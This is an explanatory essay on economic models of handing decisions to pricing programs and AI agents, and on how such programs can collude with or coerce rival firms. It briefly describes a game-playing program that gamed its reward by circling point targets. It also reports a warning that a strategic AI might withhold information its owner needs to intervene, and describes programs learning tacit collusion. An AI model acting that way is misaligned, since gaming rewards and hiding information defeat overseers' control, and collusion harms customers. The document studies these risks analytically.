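# How programs take over economic decisions from their designers, and how they may exploit markets

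## What it means for a program to take over a decision

Computer programs now make many economic decisions that employees used to make, such as setting prices in online shops, trading on financial exchanges and pricing advertising space. Some of the newest are AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each one. Many of these agents run on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. People who worry about this change often claim both that the power to decide is passing from people to programs and that programs with this power will learn to profit at the expense of the markets they work in. These claims need separate evidence, because a program can set a shop's prices for years without cheating anyone, and managers who make every decision themselves can still fix prices with a rival. A further claim, that people may one day be unable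 to take the decisions back, builds on the first.

### One price, four ways to set it

Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, holds a clearance sale of ten to twelve weeks at the end of each season and revises the prices about once a week. Until 2007, according to *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast fashion retailer* (2012), one manager per country set these prices by hand and informally, with the help of a small committee. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, describe the managers' rule of thumb, which was to cut a price if the remaining stock, at the current sales rate, would last past the end of the clearance. Managers also liked to merge two price groups into one, because that left them fewer prices to think about.

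In 2008 Zara brought in software that forecasts demand, searches for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, and recommends a price for each group of garments every week. In a field experiment across all Belgian and Irish stores, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Country managers still made the final decision. During the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops accepted the recommended price 61.0% of the time, and franchise managers accepted it 46.4% of the time. When managers chose a different price, it was more often lower than higher. The median decision was to cut the price by about a fifth, although the median recommendation was to leave it unchanged.

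A free tool for merchants on Amazon's marketplace goes further. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, the merchant picks a rule, such as undercutting the lowest price or changing the price when sales slow, sets a minimum price and optionally a maximum, and starts the tool. The software then changes the price day and night, usually within 15 minutes. The merchant can pause or rewrite the rule at any time but does not approve individual prices.

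Now suppose the merchant gives the whole job to a language-model agent. The merchant tells it to make the shop as profitable as possible by the end of the quarter, and gives it access to the accounts, a web browser and a code editor. The agent might copy a rival's prices, run trials on customers, write its own repricing program or haggle with suppliers. The merchant chose only the goal, and may never learn what method the agent chose to reach it.

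*AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek 2026) describes a similar progression in four stages. AI begins as a tool that computes while the human decides, then becomes an advisor, then a delegated agent, and finally an autonomous actor that interprets or even sets its own objectives. Korinek places algorithmic trading and advertising pricing at the delegated agent stage, and he thinks the economy is moving quickly from the advisor stage to that one.

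Engineers have drawn up scales of machine autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. More recently, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or an observer who can only switch the agent off. Role names can mean different things on different scales, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with another on which the consultant is the AI. The main argument of Feng and his colleagues is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a simple one run unattended. If they are right, a program takes over a decision only when someone hands the decision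 over or stops checking, however capable the program becomes.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Long before AI agents existed, economists had terms to describe a boss who stops checking her subordinates' decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. She will refrain if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because her own choice would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. The same happens when the boss is overloaded or has no time to check before a deadline.

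In the shop, formal authority stays with people in all three arrangements. The Zara manager may overrule every price, the merchant may switch Amazon's tool off, and the owner of the language-model agent may cancel its access. The program has more real authority in each successive arrangement, and it can also gain authority within a single one. Zara twice changed what its managers saw on the screen, without changing anyone's rights. It first displayed the revenue figure that the software was maximising, and later added a reference point to help managers interpret it. The first change had no significant effect. After both changes, franchise managers accepted recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often.

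Workload also mattered. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own shops departed from the software's advice more often, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow it more often.

An acceptance rate is still only a rough measure of real authority. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that nobody can observe the price a manager would have chosen without the recommendation. A manager who accepts €15 may already have had €15 in mind, in which case the program decided nothing. Feng and colleagues worry about the approver who has lost interest and clicks yes to everything, which looks the same in a log file.

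When a manager loses control of a decision to a program, other people or firms may gain some of that control. In economics, a principal is the person or firm on whose behalf someone else decides. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) adds "shadow principals", which are developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests a program may serve while its user believes he is in sole control. Amazon writes the pricing tool and also runs the marketplace in which the prices compete. A merchant who adopts the tool therefore cedes some control to the people who wrote its menu of rules, and "the program decides" can loosely describe a decision that another company has shaped.

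### What a market price does, and how to corrupt it

Two shops sell the same shirt, which costs each shop €10, and 100 customers will each pay up to €20 for one. If both shops charge €20, they split the customers and earn €500 apiece. But either could charge €19, win all 100 customers and earn €900, so each undercuts the other until the price is close to €10. Competition therefore pulls prices towards cost. In a market with many buyers and sellers, the price settles roughly where the amount people want to buy matches the amount on offer. People can then infer from a price rise that the good has become scarcer, without anyone having to collect the figures.

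Collusion stops the undercutting. It is explicit if the two shopkeepers agree to stay at €20 or exchange messages to that effect. It is tacit if they never communicate, but each stays at €20 because he expects that a cut to €19 would start a price war and lose him more than he would gain from the extra sales. Either way, customers pay a supracompetitive price, which is a price above the level that independent competition would produce. In market manipulation, a trader buys, sells or places orders to move a price or mislead others, and then profits from the movement. For example, he might post large buy orders that he plans to cancel, wait for other traders to raise their bids, and sell to them.

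If buyers and sellers both use bots to haggle, there may be no common price to distort. Stocker and Lehr describe a possible shift towards a "market of one", where each sale has its own negotiated price and the outcome depends on bargaining power and on who has the better bot. Customers would find it harder to spot an unfair deal, since they would have no going rate to compare it with.

Strategic exploitation here means profiting by changing how rivals, customers or rules respond, rather than by offering a better product or making a better forecast. It includes collusion and manipulation, but not a good deal of other alarming behaviour. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall that programs tracking competitors' prices once priced a textbook at $23 million, and that another pricing failure put thousands of products on sale at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Simple rules can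 produce a runaway price. Suppose one seller's rule is to charge 25% more than the rival, and the rival's rule is to charge 1% less than the first seller. Each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $23 million after 62 rounds. This is an error rather than exploitation, because nobody buys the book and so nobody gains.

Herding occurs when many traders or programs all buy or all sell at the same time. If a thousand trading programs built on similar data all sell in response to the same bad news, the price may crash, even if none of them profits from making the others sell.

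A program that simply makes better decisions is the hardest case to distinguish from one that exploits a market, because both make money. Zara's managers often made markdowns that its software had advised against, so some shoppers would have paid more if the managers had followed the advice. But the software based that advice on a forecast of demand, and the advice could work without any rival changing its behavior. A high price alone is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. A better test is whether the profit depends on other people's reactions, for instance whether the high price survives once the threat of retaliation is removed.

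A program that does what its owner wants may still fail to serve society. Korinek distinguishes direct alignment (the AI accomplishes its operator's goals) from social alignment (it serves society's goals), and thinks that better engineering can fix failures of the first kind, while the second kind needs better institutions. Pricing software that learned to collude would do very well by the first standard.

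### Fixed rules, learners and language models

How easily a program could come to exploit a market depends on how it chooses its actions. A fixed pricing rule, such as "charge 1% less than the cheapest rival, but never less than €12", sets the same price in the same situation until someone rewrites it. Its owner can work out any single price in advance, but cannot always predict what will happen when two such rules respond to each other's prices.

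Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program tries €14, records the profit, tries €16, and gradually favours the prices that earned the most in each situation, such as after a particular price from a rival. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. The designer chooses the reward, the available prices and what the program can observe, but the program learns its strategy from the results. It may learn to answer a rival's price cut with a deeper cut, even though the designer never programmed that response.

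A language-model agent is built on a model trained on text that already covers price wars and cartels, so it doesn't need to spend a long time learning in the market. Its owner directs it with written instructions, and a small change in their wording may change what it does. The agent has no table of learned values to inspect.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Wiener (1960) distinguished game-playing machines that score each move with fixed weights from those that review past games and adjust the weights. A machine that learned in this way could beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener also observed that good players study their actual opponent's record and exploit his habits, as Nelson did against the continental navies, rather than assume a perfect opponent.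 He thought this kind of study was useful in contests that have no complete theory, among which he included business competition. A program that finds and exploits its rivals' habits is partway to strategic exploitation.

Wiener's main warning was about speed. People may come to understand a machine's method only long after it has finished the task, when their criticism is too late to matter. He imagined a bottle factory running on a program for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had every right to stop the program but lacked the information to know when. Faster repricing would likewise leave less time to stop the runaway book price, since 62 rounds take two months if the sellers reprice once a day but under sixteen hours if they reprice every 15 minutes. Wiener compared people using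 such machines to a Roman whose slave was a clever Greek philosopher, and who must often have had his actions dominated by the slave instead of having his wishes obeyed. In the terms Aghion and Tirole used 37 years later, the slave had real authority without formal authority.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written a checkers program that learned from play, answered in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and says that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. In comments drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings".

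The two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel is right that the bottle factory does exactly what somebody told it to do, but his reply does not address the owner's inability to foresee the result or stop it in time. His position fits fixed rules best. It applies less fully to a reinforcement learner, because the programmer supplied the reward and the learning procedure but not the strategy. His position is still mostly convincing about blame, because if a machine's purposes trace back to people, a firm cannot excuse its conduct by blaming its pricing software.

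### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical model can prove that, under its assumptions, a sensible owner will delegate or a high price will hold, but it cannot show how often those assumptions are true. Surveys record how much authority people say they have handed over, or would hand over. Delegation experiments, in which volunteers either decide for themselves or let a program decide, record what people do, usually with modest sums at stake. Surveys and delegation experiments provide evidence about whether people hand decisions to programs, but almost none about whether those programs exploit markets.

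Simulated markets give the cleanest test of whether programs exploit markets. The researcher writes every rule, can rerun the market a thousand times, and can force one program to cut its price to see whether the others retaliate. A positive result shows that a certain kind of learning program can learn to collude without being told to. It does not show whether firms use such programs, or whether real markets stay stable long enough for them to learn. Experiments with language-model agents test systems closer to those firms can buy, and the agents' written reasoning offers clues to why they acted as they did. But a new prompt may reverse the finding, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

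Data from deployed systems can show that prices rose in an actual market, but researchers seldom see the code and often have to guess which firms use it, so they struggle to distinguish collusion from better forecasting. Lawsuits can make internal documents public, but courts rule on whether someone broke the law, and tacit collusion alone is often legal. A case report proves that something happened at least once, but it doesn't show how often it happens and usually doesn't compare it with what a person would have done in the same job. A scenario can show that a sequence of steps leading to irreversible decisions is coherent, and where people could still interrupt it. Estimating how likely that sequence is requires other kinds of evidence.

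## Economic models of when people hand decisions to programs

Economists model delegation to work out when a sensible owner would let someone else decide, given what each side knows and wants. Several of the models now applied to AI build on Aghion and Tirole's account of formal and real authority. Aghion and Tirole had human employees in mind, and their central result depends on people's tendency to put less work into a proposal when they expect the boss to ignore it.

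### Why overruling weakens effort

Aghion and Tirole imagine a boss and a subordinate who must choose one project from several. At least one project would be a disaster for each of them, so neither wants to choose blindly. The boss's favourite project would earn her a profit of B. The subordinate's favourite would bring him a private benefit of b, such as useful experience or an easier job. On average, she gets αB if they carry out his favourite, and he gets βb if they carry out hers. α and β lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more the two people want the same thing.

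First, the boss decides whether to keep formal authority or give it to the subordinate. Then both investigate the projects, each at their own cost. With probability E the boss learns every project's payoff, and with probability e the subordinate does. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. The person without authority then reports as much as they like, and the person with authority chooses a project.

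If the boss keeps authority and has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite option. If only the subordinate has learned them, she approves his proposal, because her expected payoff from it, αB, is better than nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB. The subordinate's findings change the outcome only when she has found nothing, so his marginal benefit from raising e is (1 − E)b, which falls as she becomes more likely to learn the payoffs herself.

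If she gives him authority, that reward rises to (1 − βE)b, because whatever he finds now decides the choice and her suggestion is used only if he finds nothing. When E and β are both 0.5, the reward rises from 0.5b to 0.75b. He puts in more effort, but she loses control over the choice.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, close supervision discourages a subordinate whose job is to discover something new. They contrast this with cases like embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what a wrong action looks like and closer checking improves behaviour. They conclude that a boss should keep the decisions she already knows well and hand over those that matter more to the subordinate than to her. They also find that a firm should give a boss more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere.

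That last piece of advice does not apply well to software. A pricing program searches just as hard even if its owner rejects every recommendation, so overloading the owner would reduce her control without making the program search harder. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), researchers still need to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

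### When one of the advisers is a machine

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, kept a human as the subordinate but replaced the boss's investigation with an AI. The AI learns the payoffs with probability E, at no extra cost, and then always proposes the project that the boss likes best. The boss has to choose whether the subordinate or the AI makes the final decision. The AI would choose what she wants, but if it decides, the subordinate has less reason to investigate and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

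Some numbers show how this works. Let the boss's favourite project earn 100 and the human's favourite bring him a benefit of 1. Let E and β be 0.5, and let effort cost him e²/2. He then learns the payoffs 75% of the time if he has the last word and 50% of the time if the AI has it. The equations of Athey and colleagues give the boss these expected profits:

| How close the human's interests are to the boss's | Human has the last word | AI has the last word | No AI at all |
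|---|---|---|---|
| Close (α = 0.9) | 80 | 72.5 | 90 |
| Far apart (α = 0.5) | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |

The human should make the final decision when their interests are close to the boss's, and the AI should make it otherwise. The two arrangements are equally good at α = 0.75.

The top right figure is surprising because the boss does best with no AI when interests are close. Without an AI to fall back on, the human does all the work himself. This result depends heavily on the assumed cost of effort, under which a human working alone always finds the answer. If he often failed alone, the AI would be worth much more.

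Athey and colleagues conclude that a near-perfect AI should make the decisions and eventually replace the human, while a weak AI should advise a human who wants roughly what the firm wants. But they find that a firm may choose a worse AI if human effort falls sharply as the AI improves. It could use an unreliable AI to keep the human alert, or an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the human dislikes, so that the human works to avoid them.

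Another way to choose who decides last is to compare mistakes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Zhong in which each decision-maker along a chain may correct an error or introduce a new one. Those with a higher ratio of corrections to new errors should go later. Suppose a manager fixes 60% of wrong prices but spoils 5% of right ones, while a program fixes 50% and spoils 2%. The manager's ratio is 12 and the program's is 25, so the program should go last, although it catches fewer errors. Hadfield and Koh think the final decision-maker is likely to be human for now, but they don't consider this inevitable.

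### Accuracy, misalignment and reach

In the basic version of the model by Athey and colleagues, an AI that finds an answer always does what the boss wants. Owners of real programs can't count on this, and a program may also be able to do things its owner never considered.

Suppose a shop earns 100 if it sets the right price and nothing if it sets a wrong one. The manager is right 70% of the time and the program 90% of the time, so the shop averages 70 with the manager and 90 with the program. The owner should therefore delegate pricing to the program. But suppose there is also a 1% chance, each time the program decides, that it does something else that costs 3,000, such as signing a bad supply contract. That lowers the program's average by 30, to 60, so the owner should leave pricing to the manager.

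The break-even point is one disastrous action in 150 decisions. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the owner would need to see about 450 decisions in a row without a disaster. She would learn very little from a good first month of weekly prices, which is only four or five decisions.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a program's accuracy, which is how good its beliefs are, from its misalignment, which is how far its goals differ from the owner's, and its reach, which is the set of actions and situations open to it. In the shop example, the program's beliefs are more accurate than the owner's, but the actions open to it make delegation the worse choice.

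In one of their examples, the harm from misalignment outweighs the benefit of greater accuracy. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and averages 2. If she lets Bob decide, he can first rule out one of the wrong values, which would raise her average to 2.33 if he wanted exactly what she wants. But half the time he values opening the box 4 more than she does, and the other half 3 less, so he sometimes opens it when she would be better off leaving it shut, and sometimes does the reverse. Her average with Bob is therefore 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding for herself.

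In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and goals as Alice but can reach two extra boxes, neither of which can lose money. The boxes she can reach average 0.67 each and the boxes he can reach average 1.9, so she should delegate to him even if he charges a fee. Herrmann and colleagues add that access to more options can also make things much worse if some of those options are much worse.

They also prove that handing over one type of decision is far easier to justify than handing over all of them. An owner who would let a program make any decision must agree with it, once she learns what it believes and wants, about which option is better in every case. Hardly anyone could meet that standard. An owner who hands over only a narrow set of decisions can tolerate a program that disagrees with her, provided it does better on average. It is therefore easier to justify letting Amazon's tool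 set a merchant's prices above a fixed minimum than letting a language-model agent run the whole shop. The minimum price directly limits what the tool can decide, without anyone having to improve its accuracy or goals.

An owner could also extend a program's authority gradually. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continually as evidence about the AI arrives. Herrmann and colleagues ran simulations in which an owner learned by trial and error whether to delegate, but they think this suits repeated, low-stakes decisions. Trial and error is too risky when a single mistake could ruin the firm.

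### Instructions that leave gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that misalignment is routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful owners, for reasons that economists and lawyers already know from contracts. A complete contract would state what the agent gets for every action in every situation. People can't write one because they can't foresee everything, because thinking and drafting cost money, and because a court can't verify some of what they care about. A designer who writes a reward function, the formula that scores a program's behaviour, faces much the same obstacles. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle around the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

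Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them in. Suppose an owner pays a worker for each box she moves across a room, and someone later puts a vase in her way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it because she expects to lose money, her reputation or her job if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would go straight through the vase, because breaking it doesn't reduce its reward.

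This example is weaker for language models, because the human writing they are trained on includes the idea that workers shouldn't break things. But a model may still be unable to predict what a particular owner wants when two of her goals conflict. Hadfield and Koh, writing seven years later with language-model agents in mind, still call the incompleteness unavoidable and conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

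Some gaps arise because part of the work is hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to invent faults because the shop can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis. In such cases, economists advise weakening the reward for what is easy to measure. An owner who tells an agent to maximise this quarter's profit does the opposite, because profit is easy to measure and the instruction leaves out next year's customers, the supplier's goodwill and the law on price-fixing.

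Since no contract covers everything, someone must have the right to decide the cases it leaves out. Economists usually want to give this right to the party whose choices outside the contract affect the joint profit most, which can mean selling the firm to the agent. The equivalent for a program would be a reward that includes everything the owner cares about, which she can't write down. So she has a good reason to keep the right to intervene. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a sufficiently strategic AI might respond as a human subordinate would, by withholding the information she needs to use that right.

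Other parties can also take control of decisions that the instructions don't cover. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a program can gain real authority just by choosing which options a manager sees and how to describe them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models an AI agent that operates its user's account on a platform. If the platform can veto automated use, the user and the agent have less bargaining power and less reason to invest in working together. A marketplace could, for example, block a merchant's decision to delegate.

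### Handing over a decision to influence rivals

So far a difference in goals has only hurt the owner, but when competitors are watching, she may want an agent whose goals differ from hers. *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) gives the case of a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 alone, 40 if it shares the market peacefully, and 10 if it fights a price war in which the newcomer loses money. An owner who cares about profit will share once the newcomer has arrived. The newcomer can predict this, so it enters. But if the owner has already handed pricing to a manager who is known to fight for market share regardless of profit, the newcomer stays away, and the owner keeps the 100 without fighting a price war.

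Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found a similar effect between established firms. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, each unit costs 12, and the market price is 24 minus total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one owner bases her manager's bonus 75% on profit and 25% on sales revenue. Her manager then acts as if a unit cost only 9 and makes 6. The rival manager sees this and cuts back to 3, because making more would lower his firm's profit. The first firm now earns 18 and the second earns 9.

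The second owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best bonus scheme given the other's, each firm earns 11.52, less than if neither had tried it. Customers benefit because the price falls from 16 to 14.40.

The effect reverses when firms with somewhat different products compete on price. Each owner then gains by making her manager less eager to sell, because his higher price leads the rival to raise its own. Both firms earn more and customers pay more, even though the owners never made an agreement. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, showed that competing on price and competing on quantity lead to the same outcome if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives. With linear demand and constant costs, owners only need to reward managers for a mix of their own firm's profit and its rival's. Fershtman and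 Judd had left such schemes out partly because rewarding a manager for a rival's profit would so obviously help firms collude that it might be illegal.

A program makes this kind of delegation easier in one respect, because owners can choose its goals much more freely than a manager's character, as Hadfield and Koh point out for agents that bargain. They worry that each side will keep picking a more stubborn bargainer until the two sides destroy the gains from trade.

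But the commitment only works if rivals know about it and believe it will last. Bloomfield, who studied executive pay, found that revenue-based pay was more common where a commitment to aggressive selling would bring larger benefits, but only when firms credibly disclosed the pay packages. Rivals can learn something about a pricing program by watching its prices, but they can't easily tell whether its owner will soon rewrite it, and a program that is easy to rewrite is a weak commitment. The advantage also shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows, so this theory explains delegation best in markets with a few large competitors.

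### When there is no time to check

Competition can also push an owner to delegate by leaving her too little time to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's version, an owner receives a proposal for a product that will soon be obsolete. She can approve it at once, or hold it back while she looks for something better and lose profit because of the delay.

Suppose the proposal is worth 80% as much as the best option, and at first she has a 10% chance per minute of finding that option. Ignoring interest, the model implies that if the proposal will be obsolete within 40 minutes, she should approve it without checking it. If rival software makes every price out of date in 15 minutes, her best choice is to approve every proposal unchecked.

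On an exchange where rivals act in milliseconds, a trader who takes two seconds to approve an order will miss the opportunity. The firm must therefore either let the program trade without approving each order or stay out of that kind of trading. People can still limit in advance what the program may buy and how much it may lose, and they can stop it afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, where the agent acts without approval but the boss can step in at a cost. The more it costs to stop a program, the larger the mistakes it makes sense to tolerate. If stepping in costs 50, the boss will let a mistake worth 20 stand but reverse one worth 500.

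This argument applies only in markets where the first to act takes most of the gain. It does not apply to Zara's clearance prices, which are set weekly, so a manager has days to check them.

Even among programs, faster ones aren't always more profitable. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose programs gradually learn to charge a low price. In its example, each firm earns 8 while both prices are high and loses 1 once both are low. A firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 9, and the rival loses 3. Both programs always end up charging the low price, but the firms care about how much they earn before then.

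In this model, a program gains only 1 by undercutting a high price but saves 2 by matching a low one, so it cuts faster once its rival has cut. A firm whose program learns quickly therefore also speeds up its rival's price cutting, which ends the profitable period sooner. If the rival's learning rate is fixed at 1, the firm's best rate is about 0.91. If undercutting a high price gained more than matching a low one saved, each firm would always want its program to learn faster. However, slower learning doesn't restore a manager's chance to check prices, and in this model it keeps prices high for longer.

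### What the models leave out

All of these models measure delegation by what the owner gains. Customers appear mainly as a source of demand, and a loss that falls on someone else doesn't count against the program. The models of a single owner also leave out herding. Hadfield and Koh note that copies of one agent may make the same mistake at the same time, so a 1% risk of disaster that each owner accepts for her own shop could hit all the shops at once.

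Most importantly, these models omit any change in the owner's own ability after delegating. In Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, the boss pays a fixed cost to take authority back and is then as competent as when she gave it away. Athey and colleagues let the human's effort fall, but he can start working again at any time with his skills intact.

In the shop example, the program averaged 60 and the manager 70, so the owner should not delegate. Suppose she does so anyway, perhaps because she underestimated the risk of disaster, and after a few years without practice the manager gets only 50% of prices right. Taking the decision back would now reduce the average from 60 to 50. By the same comparison, she should now leave the decision with the program, even though it has not improved.

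The psychologist Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites early evidence that sustained use of AI weakens the skills, vigilance and critical thinking that a supervisor needs. Removing the software does not restore them. According to *AI Debris* (2026), an organisation that removes it may then lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in its own people's judgement.

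Whether the loss of skill is permanent depends on how people relearn. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the speed of recovery as depending on how much skill remains, so people with almost none barely recover after the AI is gone. For example, if skill grows by 10% a month once people resume the work, a manager who has slipped from 70 to 50 gets back to 70 in about four months, but one who has slipped to 1 needs almost four years. In that model, a perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, because they never get to practise.

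The irreversibility follows from the assumption that people can build only on skill they still have. A firm can often recover much faster by hiring an experienced manager from elsewhere or sending a new one on a course. Neither is possible if every firm in the industry has delegated the same decision and the people who used to make it have retired. *The enrichment paradox* recommends regular practice without the AI, citing the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots do more manual flying. For a shop, this could mean letting the manager set some prices herself every month and accepting slightly lower profits on them.

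## Economic models of how a program can profit at a market's expense

Economists had theories of collusion and market manipulation long before firms bought pricing software. Programs fit these theories well because they react quickly and follow the same rule until someone rewrites it.

### When a high price can last

Two firms set their prices simultaneously in each period. Each earns C per period while both prices are high, and N per period when they compete. A firm that undercuts its rival earns D for one period, and both firms compete in every later period. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of one euro of profit next period. It is below 1 because money earns interest and the market may disappear before then.

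Keeping the price high for ever is worth C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D now plus δN/(1 − δ) later. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

If C is 5, D is 8 and N is 3, the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. This example ignores interest and assumes that the firms' product has an even chance of surviving each year. If a rival takes a year to answer a price cut, the discount factor is 0.5. Undercutting is then worth 11 and keeping the price high only 10, so the high price collapses. If the rival answers within a month, the discount factor per period is the twelfth root of 0.5, about 0.94, and the high price holds. It holds here for any reaction time below about nine months.

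The firms are equally patient in the monthly case, but a firm that cheats has less time to profit from the extra sales. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, note that frequent pricing makes collusion easier in this way only if firms can monitor each other perfectly. If programs detect and respond to a price cut within a day, the discount factor in the example is 0.998, so impatience does little to prevent collusion.

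But the condition shows only that firms can keep a high price once each expects the other to keep it. Two firms that expect each other to compete have no reason to stop competing, however high the discount factor. A theory that predicts high prices must also explain how the firms move from the low price to the high one.

### Committing to a rule

If a shopkeeper uses a program to match a rival's prices and rarely changes it, the rival can work out the rule and plan around it. An announcement that he will match prices is less dependable, because he may change his mind the next day. In Salcedo (2016), *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, a rarely changed program and a rival who can work out its rule are enough to push prices up.

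In Salcedo's two-day example, both firms earn 2 on any day when both charge a high price and 1 when both charge a low price. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1's program charges the low price on the first day, and on the second day it copies firm 2's first-day price. If firm 2 charges the low price on both days, it earns 2 in total. If it starts with the high price, it earns nothing that day, but it can earn 3 the next day by undercutting the program, which has copied its high price. So firm 2 raises its price on the first day purely out of self-interest, and firm 1 also earns 3 in total instead of 2.

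This works only if firm 1 is unlikely to rewrite its program overnight. If the chance of a rewrite is μ, firm 2 earns at least 3 − 2μ by starting high and at most 2 + 2μ by starting low, so starting high is certainly better if μ is below a quarter.

In the full model, the firms sell indefinitely and revise their programs at random times. If customers arrive often and revisions are rare enough, the firms' joint profits end up close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies that no firm gains by leaving on its own. Salcedo concludes that under these conditions pricing programs "inevitably lead to" collusion rather than just making it easier.

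Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in their *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, calculate that at an interest rate of 5% a year, the result holds only if owners revise their programs at most about once every 20 years. If an owner revises five times a year, far more often than that, many outcomes are possible.

In *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022), a different assumption leads to high prices again. Sellers revise their programs often, but each chooses a new program based only on the rival's current one, not on past ones. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns about the monopoly profit or more.

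Lamba and Zhuk defend the assumption by showing what competition would require without it. Suppose both sellers always charge the competitive price, and one of them switches to a program that copies its rival. The rival would like to accept this offer of higher prices. To make the switch unprofitable, the sellers would have to follow an intricate path, and one such path runs through thirteen always-competitive programs in a row before an irregular series of changes. Lamba and Zhuk reasonably find that unrealistic, but their prediction therefore rests on a judgement about which strategies people would use. The prediction also requires each seller to learn the other's rule from its prices, which is easier if the rule is simple copying than if the program keeps learning.

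### Reacting first

In Salcedo's model, both firms consider the future, but Brown and MacKay show that a single fast program can raise prices even when its rival cares only about today's profit. In their example, costs are zero and each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × the other firm's price. The slow firm can change its price once per period, and the fast firm's program responds to that price immediately.

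Suppose the program charges 1.93 if the slow firm charges 2.15. If the slow firm charges anything else, the program responds with the price that maximizes its own profit. The slow firm's best alternative is 1.14, which the program answers with 1.05. The slow firm then earns 0.76, the same as it earns at 2.15, so it gains nothing by charging a different price.

| Arrangement | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
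|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms set prices at the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Instant program, owner can always rewrite it | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Instant program, owner never rewrites it | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Brown and MacKay call this coercion. The fast firm earns more than it would in a cartel, and the slow firm gains almost nothing. In some versions of the model, customers are worse off than under a cartel.

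The large effect depends on the owner not changing the program. Once the slow firm has posted a price of 2.15, the fast firm could earn about 1.4 by dropping its own price to 1.38. If the owner could rewrite the program at any moment, the slow firm would expect that cut, and prices would fall back to 1.05 and 1.14.

The slow firm doesn't need to know that the program exists. Suppose the program immediately matches any price the slow firm sets. If the slow firm raised its price from 1 to 2 while the program stayed at 1, it would lose every customer. With matching, its sales fall only from 0.75 to 0.5 and its profit rises from 0.75 to 1. A manager who tests different prices and looks only at her own sales will conclude that her customers are loyal, and will settle on 2, the cartel price. Brown and MacKay prove that a fast program can push up the price of a rival that learns by trial and error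 in this way. The program profits by distorting the slow firm's price experiments, which resembles market manipulation more than collusion.

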